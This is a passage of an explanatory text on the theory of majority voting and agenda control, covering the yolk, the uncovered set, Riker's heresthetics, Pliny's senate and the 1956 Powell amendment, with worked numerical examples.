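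Other populations have no such point, however large they are. Suppose 1,001 people share A's ideal point, 1,001 share B's and 1,001 share C's. Any two camps form a majority, just as any two members did, so the yolk still has a radius of 1.17. If there were only two united camps, the larger one could defeat every alternative to its ideal point.

Perfectly united camps are an extreme case. An electorate spread evenly across an equilateral triangle, instead of gathered at the three corners, still has no point that satisfies Tovey's definition, but the radius of its yolk is only about an eighth as large. The spread of opinion between the camps protects a large electorate, and size does little without it.

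A shrinking yolk does not mean that a Condorcet winner becomes more likely. Tovey examined the one case that earlier theorems had left open. With an even number of voters in two dimensions, an unbeaten policy can survive small changes in preferences. With four voters, such a policy almost surely exists. With 22 voters whose ideal points are drawn at random from any reasonably spread distribution, the chance is below 1%. So large groups almost never have an unbeaten policy, but many have a centre that a setter could move them away from only with a lot of work.

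### Computing the order of votes

The quick methods that Bredereck and colleagues found for ordering a fixed list of options differ between the two main parliamentary procedures.

Under the amendment procedure, the setter first compares every pair of options to find the top cycle. If her favourite is in it, a loop of majority victories runs through every option in the top cycle. She lists these options in the order of the loop, so that each beats the one before and her favourite comes last. The other options can go anywhere in the list because they lose to everything in the top cycle.

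Under the successive procedure, members accept or reject options one at a time. The agenda setter builds the list from the back, starting with her favourite in last place. She then adds options to the front one by one, choosing at each step any option that no majority prefers to everything already on the list. She stops when she has placed every option or none of the rest qualifies. If she places them all, her favourite wins.

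For 100 members and 20 options, the method for the amendment procedure takes on the order of 48,000 elementary steps, a trivial amount of work for a laptop. If the rankings have gaps, finding the possible winners is NP-hard in the worst case, but it can still be easy when there are few options.

Voters in the tests were protected because the setter had nothing to exploit. Bredereck and colleagues took 135 sets of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of real preference data, each with 5 to 14,081 voters. They calculated what share of the losing options a setter could turn into winners by reordering the list.

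| Procedure | Three or four options (108 sets) | Seven or more options (27 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | 0% | 3.5% |
| Successive | 15.7% | 8.1% |

An average of zero in the first cell means all 108 of those sets had a Condorcet winner. The figures for the successive procedure are higher because a Condorcet winner can lose under that procedure if it comes to a vote too early.

These tests are not evidence against McKelvey's theorem, because it relies on the power to draft new options and they leave that power out. They do suggest that someone who can only reorder existing proposals will seldom find a cycle to exploit, at least under the amendment procedure.

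### Agendas in a flying club and in the laboratory

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes a large flying club that was about to vote on the size and composition of its fleet. Charles Plott and Michael Levine, who were both members, designed an agenda to bring about the fleet they favoured, and the club chose that fleet.

Levine and Plott (1977), in *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, consider groups that narrow a large set of options and then follow a fixed procedure to choose among those that remain. If the group votes first on the size of a fleet and then on the type of aircraft, the first vote is between two sets of fleets, unlike a vote between two policies. A member must choose between the sets before she knows which fleet the group would pick from each.

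An invented example shows how much this can matter. A club with three members is choosing between a large and a small fleet, and between basic and advanced planes. The members rank the four combinations like this.

| Member | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large, basic | Small, basic | Small, advanced | Large, advanced |
| 2 | Large, advanced | Large, basic | Small, advanced | Small, basic |
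| 3 | Small, advanced | Small, basic | Large, basic | Large, advanced |

The large basic fleet is the Condorcet winner. Suppose that in the first vote each member backs the side containing her favourite fleet. If the club votes on size first, large wins 2–1, then basic beats advanced 2–1, and the club gets the Condorcet winner. If it votes on type first, advanced wins 2–1, then small beats large 2–1, and the club gets the small advanced fleet, although members 1 and 2 both prefer the large basic one. Under the amendment procedure with sincere voting, the Condorcet winner would have won in any order of votes, but here the setter could defeat it just by choosing which question came first.

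The real flying club held one meeting with one agenda, so we can't tell from it what a different agenda would have produced. Plott and Levine then ran several series of laboratory experiments. They concluded that within a range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but they did not yet know where that range ends.

Conversation among members seems to be one limit on an agenda setter's influence. The follow-up study *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) regards that influence as clearly established for experiments that severely restricted talk among the members, but leaves open how far the finding extends beyond them. In the invented club, a short conversation would have been enough for member 2 to learn what the others wanted. She could then have voted for basic planes in the first round and got her second choice instead of her third.

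Committees behave differently when they talk freely and make their own proposals. Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1978. They asked five-member committees to choose a point in a two-dimensional space by majority rule, and paid the members according to the point chosen. When an unbeaten policy existed, it predicted the outcomes better than any rival theory they compared. When none existed, the outcomes were much less scattered than the chaos theorems led people to expect.

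Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, compared simple majority rule with a closed rule, which restricts the amendments members can offer. They also used a nonmonetary way of giving people preferences. In all cases the core, or set of unbeaten policies, predicted the committees' choices fairly accurately.

These results fit the geometry well. Nobody in Fiorina and Plott's committees had sole control of the agenda, and a member who disliked a proposal could propose an alternative. Since almost any policy far from the centre loses to something closer to it, open proposals should tend to pull a committee back towards the centre. The experiments are therefore poor evidence about what would happen if one person made all the proposals.

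### When members return favours

In both the theorems and the flying club, the votes are steps towards one decision. Committees also vote on separate projects, such as a road, a bridge and a dam. The order of those votes should make no difference to members who care only about their own gains. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy tested this with 225 participants at the University of Konstanz in 2008 and 2009.

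Each committee had three members and voted on three proposals, any number of which could pass. Each proposal, if passed, gave a different member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the other two. Everyone knew these figures. Selfish members would reject each proposal 2–1, whatever the voting order, even though passing all three would leave every member 2 points better off. The participants played twelve rounds with changing partners, so nobody could build a reputation.

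A chair chose the order of the proposals in some sessions, and a computer chose it at random in others. Fischbacher and Schudy also varied whether members could see how the others had voted. The table shows the share of members who voted for a proposal that would reduce their own points.

| Who set the order | Ballot | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Secret | 35% | 22% | 10% |
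| Chair | Secret | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| Computer | Open | 67% | 40% | 15% |
| Chair | Open | 75% | 51% | 28% |

Early proposals did far better in every version. Members supported them in the hope of a favour in return, but by the third vote they could no longer expect one. The chairs understood this and put their own proposal first in 61% of cases, second in 31% and last in 8%. They chose the first place more often as the rounds went on.

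Most of the punishment chairs received for this came from the members they had put last. In secret ballots, 19% of these members supported a first proposal that benefited the chair, compared with 48% when it benefited someone else. In open ballots, the figures were 60% and 76%. Members in second place had more to gain from the chair's goodwill, and 87% of them backed the chair's proposal in open ballots.

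When the ballot was secret, chairs repaid support significantly more often than other members did. Committees with a chair also passed more proposals on average (in open ballots, 2.16 compared with 1.75 without a chair), but the increase was statistically significant only when chairs put their own proposal second.

The order of votes can matter even where no cycle exists and each proposal stands alone. Open voting helped the chair, because members could see whom to reward. The members in this experiment were students who played for about 12.50 euros each and knew one another's preferences. The effect may well be weaker where members have to guess what the others want.

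### Tullock's question

The economist Gordon Tullock wondered why the majority decisions of actual groups look so stable when, in theory, almost every policy can lose to another. In the 1960s he argued informally that cycles would not matter much if voters were spread evenly over a rectangle and a rule prevented "hairsplitting", meaning proposals that differ only trivially from the current policy. According to Tovey, later writers seemed first to prove this argument and then to disprove it, but had done neither.

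The yolk makes Tullock's idea easy to check. The bound implies that every proposal that beats $c$ lies within $2r$ of it, so a rule against changes smaller than that would make $c$ unbeatable as the current policy. In the five-member council with the small yolk, forbidding changes of less than 1 million would be enough. The council of A, B and C would need a minimum change of more than 2.34 million, which is a lot when no member wants to add more than 4 million in total. Tovey proved that, in any number of dimensions, any minimum change, however small, makes a stable policy almost certain to exist once a centred population is large enough.

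Tovey gets the same result if voters are slightly reluctant to change. Suppose they support a proposal only when it brings the policy closer to their ideal point by more than some threshold. If the current policy is $c$, then for any proposal, at least half of the voters have ideal points no more than $r$ beyond $c$ in the proposal's direction, so none of these voters can gain more than $r$. With a threshold of $r$ or more, nothing beats $c$. People might have such a threshold because change is costly or uncertain, or because they can't tell two similar budgets apart. Tovey notes that Salant and Goodstein had independently proposed a similar model and found promising support for it in experiments.

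Even a small threshold would have forced the setter to change her plan in the four-vote example. Her first proposal, (2.9, 2.9), brought the policy only 0.06 million closer to what B and C wanted, so it would have failed if they had insisted on a gain of at least 0.1 million. She could still have tried (2.5, 2.5), which offers each of them a gain of about 0.25 million, so a threshold of this size would have slowed her down but not stopped her.

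These explanations work best for large, centred populations. Tovey doubts that real groups are perfectly centred, though he thinks data on the US Senate look consistent with it. He also shows that a less centred population needs a larger threshold. Other writers point to the committees and rules of legislatures, which keep many proposals from reaching a vote.

Stability is also weak evidence that agenda setters lack power. A setter who has brought the group to her ideal point has no reason to make another proposal. If nobody else can make one, the policy stays there, and the group looks as stable as one that has reached a compromise.

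## Riker's heresthetics and the changing of dimensions

The chaos theorems assume that the issues are fixed and that the agenda setter can vary only the proposals. In politics, people also fight over what a decision is about. A party losing a vote on school funding may do better if it can make the vote about race. William Riker, an American political scientist, built a theory of politics around such moves. Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle, in *William Harrison Riker*, credit him with introducing game theory and social choice theory to political science.

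### Winning without persuading

Riker called his subject heresthetics, from a Greek word for choosing. A *Comment* on his essay about the ratification of the US Constitution quotes his definition of it as "the manipulation of the structure of tastes and alternatives within which decisions are made". *In Riker's Footsteps* (2009) shortens this to the art and science of political manipulation.

Riker distinguished rhetoric from heresthetics as ways to win. A speaker who uses rhetoric tries to change what her listeners want or believe, while someone who uses heresthetics arranges the situation so that people join her side, or have to, given what they already want. In the earlier example of a council with a surplus to spend, a member who wanted the tax cut could have made a speech about the burden on households. She could also have arranged for the council to vote between police and roads first,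 and the tax cut would then have won without anyone changing their mind.

That second plan is an example of agenda control, one of three devices that Riker described. Another is strategic voting, which includes sophisticated voting and vote trading. The third is changing the dimensions of the decision by adding or removing an issue.

Adding an issue works because voters have views on many things that a given vote doesn't involve. In a policy space with axes for school aid and segregation, every voter has a position on both. If all the proposals treat segregation the same way, only the positions on school aid affect the vote. A proposal that also changes segregation policy makes voters' positions on segregation matter too, and it can split a majority that agreed about school aid.

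Changing the dimensions of a vote often depends on language, which makes it hard to separate from rhetoric. According to *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (Policy & Politics, 2018), politicians who have failed to persuade people of an unpopular policy can still win by reframing it to appeal to attitudes those people already hold. Drew, Endo and Noguchi, who apply the idea to mergers of local governments, also define heresthetics in terms of an audience's latent attitudes. In principle, reframing differs from persuasion because it changes which of a voter's attitudes matter, not the attitudes themselves, but it is hard to tell from the vote alone which has happened.

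### Pliny and the freedmen

One of Riker's favourite cases comes from the Roman senate in AD 105. The consul Afranius Dexter had died violently, and the senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen, or former slaves. Nobody knew whether his household had killed him or, if so, whether he had ordered it. The senator Pliny the Younger described the debate in a letter, which is translated on the website Roman Letters. Pliny proposed releasing the freedmen after interrogation, another senator proposed banishing them to an island, and a third proposed putting them to death.

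Pliny doesn't list anyone's second choice, but he remarks that banishment is closer to acquittal than to execution, since a banished man keeps his life. That suggests the following preferences.

| Camp | First choice | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquittal | Acquittal | Banishment | Death |
| Banishment | Banishment | Acquittal | Death |
| Death | Death | Banishment | Acquittal |

The preferences are single-peaked along a line from lenient to severe, with banishment in the middle, so there is no cycle. Suppose 42 senators favoured acquittal, 30 banishment and 28 death. Banishment would then beat acquittal 58–42 and death 72–28, so it would be the Condorcet winner.

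The supporters of banishment sat with the supporters of death, planning to defeat acquittal first and settle their own disagreement afterwards. Pliny objected that people who wanted such different sentences could not vote as one side, and he demanded that the senate count each camp separately. With the invented numbers, counting them separately changes the result.

| Procedure | Votes | Outcome |
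|---|---|---|
| Acquittal against punishment, then banishment against death | 58–42 for punishment, then 72–28 for banishment | Banishment |
| Three separate counts, with sincere voting | Acquittal 42, banishment 30, death 28 | Acquittal |
| Three separate counts, with the death camp backing banishment | Banishment 58, acquittal 42 | Banishment |

Before any three-way count, the senator who had proposed death withdrew his motion and joined the supporters of banishment. Pliny thought the senator feared that acquittal would win. Pliny had used agenda control, and his opponent answered with strategic voting. In the translation, acquittal had more supporters than the other two proposals combined, but then it would have won anyway and the switch would have been pointless. The story makes more sense if acquittal had more supporters than either of the others alone.

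Pliny reports that one of the two remaining proposals won but doesn't say which. Whitton, in *The art of persuasion in Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, believes that Pliny secured an acquittal. For acquittal to win with the invented numbers, at least 9 of the 28 senators who favoured death would have had to join Pliny's side. But Pliny also writes that these senators followed their leader, which points to banishment. If banishment won, Pliny gained nothing from his manoeuvre, and the senators who favoured death avoided acquittal, their last choice.

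Pliny may have failed, but his plan shows that an agenda setter doesn't need a cycle if she can change how the group counts votes. A Condorcet winner wins under the amendment procedure in any order of voting, but it can lose a three-way count.

### The Powell amendment

In 1956 the US House of Representatives considered a bill to give states federal money to build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from New York, proposed an amendment to withhold the money where authorities defied the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated public schools. The Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment* reported his argument that federal aid would otherwise help Southern districts get around the ruling. The House adopted the amendment by 225 votes to 192 on 5 July, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*, and then rejected the amended bill.

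Riker divided the House into three blocs. Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) gives the preferences he attributed to them.

| Bloc | First choice | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |

Any two of the three blocs together had a majority. Republicans and Northern Democrats preferred the amended bill to the original, the two Democratic blocs preferred the original to no bill, and Republicans and Southern Democrats preferred no bill to the amended one. These preferences form a majority cycle. The House voted first on the amendment and then on the bill, so the amendment passed and the amended bill then failed.

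Without the amendment, the original bill would have passed. The Republicans therefore moved from their last choice to their first, while the Southern Democrats dropped from their first to their second. The Northern Democrats did worst, since they voted for the version they liked best and ended up with no bill. Powell may not have minded, if he preferred no aid to aid for segregated schools.

Political scientists call a change like this a killer amendment. Finocchiaro and Jenkins's *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* sets three conditions: the original bill would beat the status quo, the amended bill would beat the original, and the status quo would beat the amended bill. These can't all hold if the options lie on a single dimension, preferences are single-peaked and members vote sincerely, because there is then no cycle, so the amendment has to bring in a second issue.

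The Northern Democrats could have saved the bill by voting against the amendment. The Harvard Crimson had warned in March that the amendment would probably kill school aid, though it expected Southern senators to defeat the bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins suggest that members sometimes vote sincerely on an amendment because they fear their constituents would not understand a tactical vote. A Northern Democrat would have had to explain why he had voted against desegregation to help schools.

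Killer amendments seem to be rare. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched the House's recorded votes from 1953 to 2004 and found only five possible killer amendments. Earlier researchers had also identified five across American history, all involving race.

### Does voting reveal what the people want?

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker used cases like these to attack what he called populism, the idea that elections reveal the will of the people and that governments should carry it out. He defended a more modest view, which he called liberalism, that elections are valuable because they let voters remove officials.

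Riker's argument starts from the fact that the same preferences can produce different winners under different voting rules. In the example of Pliny's senate, acquittal wins a three-way count if everyone votes sincerely, but banishment beats each alternative in a pairwise vote. Riker also argued that no rule is clearly the right one, based on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can at once respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options solely by how voters rank that pair, and deny any single voter the power to decide everything.

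Riker also argued that politicians can manipulate any voting rule, and that observers can't identify the manipulated results because they see votes, not preferences. He concluded that no result can count as the will of the people.

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), a book-length reply to Riker, Gerry Mackie argues that reasonable voting rules usually agree when applied to the preferences people actually hold. He also rejects two of Arrow's requirements, that a rule must cope with every conceivable set of rankings and that it must rank each pair of options in isolation. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues include him among several authors who argue that majority cycles are rare in practice, but add that the field as a whole has not accepted this.

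Mackie also re-examined Riker's historical cases. In Mackie (2003), *Assuming irrational actors*, the chapter on the Powell amendment, he points out that Riker gave two accounts of it. Riker first claimed that the House either had a natural cycle or was manipulated by opponents of school aid who voted strategically. He later dropped the natural cycle and argued that constituents' irrational preferences kept legislators who supported both aid and desegregation from voting tactically. But Mackie found that when the same issues came up in 1957, the same legislators did vote tactically against the desegregation amendment.

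That seems to be strong evidence against Riker's later explanation, although the 1956 defeat might have made a tactical vote easier to explain to constituents. The Clarence Mitchell Papers' *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation* records that the House rejected the amendment in 1957 and killed the school bill anyway. If the bill also lacked a majority without the amendment in 1956, Powell's amendment didn't cause its defeat.

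Riker's defenders also have evidence on this point. Finocchiaro and Jenkins cite work by Evans and colleagues, who found the party's private counts of how members intended to vote in 1956. In those counts, enough Southern Democrats favoured the plain bill, or leaned that way, for it to have passed easily. Members might have changed their minds before a vote, but the counts come from the right year and concern the right bill. They make it more likely that the amendment killed the bill, as Riker claimed, even if he was wrong about why the Northern Democrats let it happen.

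Reviewers disagreed about how far Mackie had undermined Riker's argument. Levmore, in *Public Choice Defended*, praised many of Mackie's points but defended public choice more broadly. Riker's supporters can also argue that the small number of known cycles doesn't settle the matter. Members never vote on most pairs of options, and a cycle among options that nobody compared would not appear in the record.

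This reply defends Riker's claim that manipulation can be hard to detect, but it doesn't fully establish his conclusion. The earlier council of A, B and C had no Condorcet winner, yet its members' preferences clearly ruled out the budget at (6.7, 6.7), which all three liked less than the starting budget. Those preferences did not single out one of the reasonable budgets. It would be more accurate to call the will of such a group vague than meaningless, and the agenda setter's power is to choose among the options it leaves open.

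Some writers welcome the instability that worried Riker. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part II* gives the example of three equal factions dividing a tax. If two agree to pay a sixth each and leave two-thirds to the third, the losing faction can offer one of the winners a better deal and form a new majority. No coalition can make an unfair division permanent, whereas a single majority faction could. This defence assumes that the losers can make a proposal. If one person controls the agenda, she can stop the process as soon as it reaches a division she likes.

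### Deliberation and the search for a shared dimension

If adding a dimension can create a cycle, discussion might help prevent one by getting people to judge the options along a single dimension. List and colleagues tested this with nine Deliberative Polls, in each of which a random sample of people received balanced briefing material and then spent a weekend discussing issues in small groups and questioning experts. Across the polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues, before and after the discussions.

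The participants could avoid a cycle by reaching what List calls meta-agreement, which is agreement on what the disagreement is about, even if they still disagreed on what to do. People discussing energy, for example, might come to see coal, natural gas and wind as points on a line from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive. If everyone's preferences are then single-peaked along that line, Black's median voter theorem applies and there is no cycle.

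List and colleagues measured how close a group came to this by finding the ordering of the options that fits the most people. If $m$ out of $n$ people have single-peaked preferences along that ordering, the group's score is

$$S = \frac{m}{n} .$$

Pliny's senate would score 1. Riker's three blocs in the House, if equal in size, would score 2/3, the lowest possible score with three options and no ties.

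The average score rose by 0.101 across the thirteen issues. The gains depended on how much public attention the issue had already received and on how well participants did on a factual quiz at the end of the weekend. Ten of the issues had enough quiz questions to split the participants into a better-informed and a less-informed half.

| Earlier public attention | Change for everyone | Better-informed half | Less-informed half |
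|---|---|---|---|
| Low (such as electricity policy in Texas) | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate (goals for electricity supply) | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High (such as the British monarchy) | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

More participants came to rank the options along a common line, even though agreement about the best option fell slightly on average. The increase was larger among better-informed participants, which suggests that learning contributed, though people who learn more may differ in other ways too. List and colleagues describe their estimates of statistical error as rough. In one poll, in New Haven, they varied the order in which groups discussed two topics, and the results suggested that most of the increase came from the discussions at the event.

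Deliberation therefore makes some cycles less likely, mainly on issues that people haven't thought much about. It doesn't remove the influence of whoever organises it. The organisers chose the options, and the option with majority support changed on eight of the thirteen issues. They took care to balance the briefing material and train neutral moderators. A less scrupulous organiser could leave out jobs and present energy purely as a choice between cost and the environment, and so encourage participants to adopt the dimension that suited her.

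### One issue at a time

A group can also reduce the number of dimensions by rule. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered what happens if members vote on one dimension at a time. If voters prefer options closer to their own positions, the median position on each dimension wins.

In the earlier example of a council, the ideal changes to the police and parks budgets for A, B and C are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), in millions. The median is 0 for police, where they want 0, 4 and 0, and also for parks, where they want 0, 0 and 4. If the status quo is the plan to add 1 million to each budget, a vote on police changes it to (0, 1), and a vote on parks then changes it to (0, 0). After that, no change to a single budget can win a majority.

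Political scientists call such a result a structure-induced equilibrium because its stability depends on the rules as well as the members' preferences. B and C both prefer (1, 1) to (0, 0), so (1, 1) would win 2–1 if the council could vote on both budgets together.

The result is stable but not neutral, since it is A's ideal point. A reached it by the same two votes in the earlier example, when she controlled the agenda. A rule requiring votes on one issue at a time would give her the same victory without her having to manipulate the agenda.

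When members' views on one issue depend on the outcome of another, the order of the issues can also matter, as it did in the invented flying club.

Riker doubted that rules could solve the problem for good, because groups choose their rules too. B and C would both benefit from suspending the rule that keeps them from restoring (1, 1), and together they have the votes to do it. Rules can still protect a result if changing them takes a larger majority or a long time, or if members expect to need the same protection later.

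### Who decides what goes into one text

When a group's decision depends on whether it votes on issues together or separately, the person who decides which issues go into one proposal has a great deal of power. Suppose the council has settled at (0, 0) and B may draft a single proposal that the others can only accept or reject. He wants more for police but needs C's vote, so he adds something for parks.

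| Proposal, starting from (0, 0) | Supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million more for police | B | Fails 2–1 |
| 1.2 million more for parks | C | Fails 2–1 |
| Both increases in one text | B and C | Passes 2–1 |

C accepts the combined text because it brings the budget slightly closer to what he wants, reducing his squared distance from 16 to 15.68. B's falls from 16 to 2.88. If C had drafted the text, he could have proposed 1.2 million for police and 2.8 million for parks, which B would have accepted just as narrowly. If A had drafted it, she could have kept the two increases separate and let both fail.

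B's proposal needs only one vote, so he doesn't have to lead the council through a long series of amendments, and members who look ahead have no later vote to worry about. He does need to know roughly how much parks money will satisfy C, and he needs to keep the proposal from being amended or split. If C could amend it, C could propose (1.1, 2.7) instead, which A would support because it is slightly closer to no change. If A could demand separate votes on the two increases, neither would pass.

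Combining issues created a majority for B, but it destroyed one for the school bill in Riker's account of 1956. The bill's supporters needed to keep an issue out of the text, and Powell was able to put it in. Finocchiaro and Jenkins note that a majority can usually prevent this by refusing to let the amendment be offered, which leaves the power over the text with whoever decides which amendments the chamber may consider.

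## The uncovered set as a limit when voters look ahead

In Riker's account of the 1956 school bill, the Northern Democrats voted for the amendment they liked and then lost the whole bill in the next vote. McKelvey's theorem also assumes this kind of sincere voting. Members who know the full agenda can do better by looking ahead. In the 1980s, political scientists found that under the amendment procedure, this foresight prevents absurd outcomes, such as a budget that every member likes less than the status quo. But it often doesn't stop a setter from getting her ideal point, especially in a small group.

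### Working backwards from the last vote

If the setter must announce every proposal and the order of votes in advance, and can't change them later, sophisticated voters can use backward induction, reasoning from the last vote back to the first.

*Agendas in legislative decision-making* (Horan 2021) explains why assuming that voters look ahead gives a single prediction when their number is odd and nobody is indifferent. In the final vote, voters gain nothing by voting against their preferences. In the vote before it, each option leads to a known final policy, so voters are again choosing between two policies, and the majority gets the one it prefers. The same reasoning applies to every earlier vote.

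The four-vote agenda that led the council of A, B and C from (1, 1) to (6.7, 6.7) ended with a vote in which (6.7, 6.7) could beat only (−2.8, −2.8). Members who look ahead would therefore treat a third-round vote for (−2.8, −2.8) as a vote for (6.7, 6.7), and (−2.8, −2.8) would lose to any policy that could have survived until then. So the winner of the second vote would be the final outcome. In that vote, (2.9, −2.8) would beat (2.9, 2.9) but lose to (1, 1).

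Members who have worked this out vote as follows.

| Vote | Proposal | Final policy if it passes | Final policy if it fails | Votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.9, 2.9) | (2.9, −2.8) | (1, 1) | B |
| 2 | (2.9, −2.8) | (2.9, −2.8) | (1, 1) | B |
| 3 | (−2.8, −2.8) | (6.7, 6.7) | (1, 1) | None |
| 4 | (6.7, 6.7) | (6.7, 6.7) | (1, 1) | None |

The first proposal fails 2–1 and (1, 1) survives to the end because C changes his vote. He slightly prefers (2.9, 2.9) to (1, 1), but he can see that A and B would then replace it with (2.9, −2.8), where his squared distance is 54.65, compared with 10 at (1, 1).

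Foresight also changes which place on the agenda is best. When the council voted sincerely on its surplus, the option that entered last always won. Horan proves that when voters look ahead, the option that enters last in any amendment agenda can win only if it is a Condorcet winner.

### Covering

Nicholas Miller introduced the uncovered set in 1980. A policy $x$ covers a policy $y$ if $x$ beats $y$ and also beats everything that $y$ beats. The uncovered set consists of the policies that no other policy covers.

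Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with four policies. It has the same structure as the council's dispute over its surplus, with one option added. Suppose that option is hiring private guards, which every member ranks just below police.

| Member | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Police | Guards | Roads | Tax cut |
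| 2 | Roads | Tax cut | Police | Guards |
| 3 | Tax cut | Police | Guards | Roads |

Guards beat roads 2–1 and lose to everything else. Police beats guards and roads, so police covers guards. Only the tax cut beats police, but it doesn't cover police because it loses to roads, which police beats. Similar reasoning shows that nothing covers roads or the tax cut. The uncovered set is therefore police, roads and the tax cut. The top cycle also includes guards, because a loop of majority victories runs through all four options.

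Suppose police is the status quo, and the setter, who has no vote, likes guards best and roads second. If members vote sincerely, she can propose the tax cut, then roads, then guards, and each will beat the one before it. The council ends up with guards, although every member prefers police.

Members who look ahead would not let that happen, but the setter could still get roads by proposing roads first and the tax cut second. Although a majority prefers police to roads, police would lose to the tax cut in the second vote, while roads would beat it. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between the tax cut and roads, and members 1 and 2 choose roads.

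If every member prefers $x$ to $y$, then $x$ covers $y$, meaning that $x$ beats both $y$ and every policy that $y$ beats. If a majority prefers $y$ to a third policy $z$, everyone in that majority also prefers $x$ to $y$, and therefore $x$ to $z$, so $x$ beats $z$ too. In the council of A, B and C, all three members prefer (1, 1) to (6.7, 6.7), so (1, 1) covers (6.7, 6.7).

Miller also gave an equivalent test, under which a policy is uncovered if it beats every other policy either directly or in two steps, by beating a third policy that beats the other one. The test assumes there are no ties. Where ties are possible, writers have used several slightly different definitions of covering, which *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (Miller 2006) compares.

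### Shepsle and Weingast's theorem

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast applied covering to agenda control in 1984. Their result is that the outcome can't be a policy that the status quo covers. Feld and colleagues explained in 1989 that this holds when the setter fixes an amendment agenda in advance and the members know which policies on it beat which and vote with foresight.

The proof uses backward induction. Suppose the status quo enters first. Each proposal's result is the policy that the council would finally adopt if that proposal won its vote. The status quo survives if and only if it beats every result. In the four-vote example, the results are (2.9, −2.8) for the first two proposals and (6.7, 6.7) for the last two, and (1, 1) beats both.

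If the status quo doesn't survive, the council adopts the first proposal's result, $y$. Every proposal on the list up to and including $y$ then has $y$ as its result, and $y$ beats the results of all the later ones. If the status quo covered $y$, it would beat $y$ and everything that $y$ beats. It would therefore beat every result and survive, which contradicts the assumption that it doesn't.

The setter needs at most two votes to reach any policy that the status quo does not cover. If $y$ beats the status quo, she proposes only $y$. Otherwise, some $z$ beats the status quo and loses to $y$, so she proposes $y$ first and $z$ second. A majority accepts $y$ because rejecting it would lead to $z$.

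This leaves the setter a lot of power over the three-member council. A's earlier plan to propose (0, 1) and then her ideal point, (0, 0), fails against members with foresight, because B and C can see that accepting (0, 1) would lead to (0, 0). But the plan works if she reverses the order. B or C could also get their own ideal point if they set the agenda.

| Setter | First proposal | Second proposal | Final policy if the first fails | Votes for the first |
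|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | A and B |
| B | (4, 0) | (2.9, 2.9) | (2.9, 2.9) | A and B |
| C | (0, 4) | (2.9, 2.9) | (2.9, 2.9) | A and C |

When B sets the agenda, A votes for a plan that raises her squared distance from 2 to 16, because (2.9, 2.9) would raise it to 16.82. A and C could stop him by agreeing to support (1, 1) in both votes. But C prefers (2.9, 2.9) to (1, 1), so he would be tempted to break the agreement in the second vote, and A would have to trust him not to.

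Shepsle and Weingast drew a similar conclusion from their own examples. Feld and colleagues report that the two thought the constraint was loose and that a setter could typically get an outcome at or near her ideal point, but point out that the examples had only three voters.

A common parliamentary rule restricts the setter much more. If the status quo has to enter last, the final policy must beat it in a direct vote, whether or not members look ahead. Feld and colleagues note that the setter can then do no better than make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of her favourite policy among those that beat the status quo. For A, that would be a plan close to (0, 0.84), which cancels the police increase but keeps most of the increase for parks. C would barely prefer it to (1, 1).

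### McKelvey's bound

McKelvey showed in 1986 that the uncovered set lies within $4r$ of the yolk's centre $c$, where $r$ is the yolk's radius. The proof uses the earlier result that a proposal can win a single vote only if it lies at most $2r$ further from $c$ than the policy it would replace.

Suppose $y$ is more than $4r$ further from $c$ than $x$ is. Any policy that $y$ beats can be at most $2r$ closer to $c$ than $y$ is, so it must still be more than $2r$ further out than $x$. It therefore loses to $x$, and so does $y$. In symbols,

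$$\lVert y - c \rVert > \lVert x - c \rVert + 4r \quad \Rightarrow \quad x \text{ covers } y .$$

Taking $x = c$ shows that the centre covers everything more than $4r$ away from it.

For A, B and C, $r$ is about 1.17 million, so the bound is a circle with a radius of 4.69 million. It excludes (6.7, 6.7), which is 7.82 million from the centre, and (−2.8, −2.8), which is 5.62 million from it. The unanimity rule excludes more policies, because it rules out everything outside the triangle formed by the three ideal points, and the circle contains that whole triangle. The furthest ideal point is 3.06 million from the centre.

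Feld, Grofman and colleagues (1987) reduced the bound to $3.7r$ in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, and their preliminary calculations suggested about $2.83r$ for three voters. Even the smaller circle contains the whole triangle of A, B and C. They report that the uncovered set is the entire triangle when three voters are at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

The bound is much more useful for the five-member council with the small yolk. The yolk's radius is about 0.5 million, so the uncovered set lies within about 2 million of the centre, although four of the five ideal points are roughly 10 million away. When members voted sincerely, the member at (10, 0) could eventually get from (0, 0) to her ideal point, though she needed at least ten votes. If they look ahead, no amendment agenda of any length can take her there. The status quo is about 0.5 million from the centre,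 so by the formula above it covers everything more than about 2.5 million from the centre, including her ideal point.

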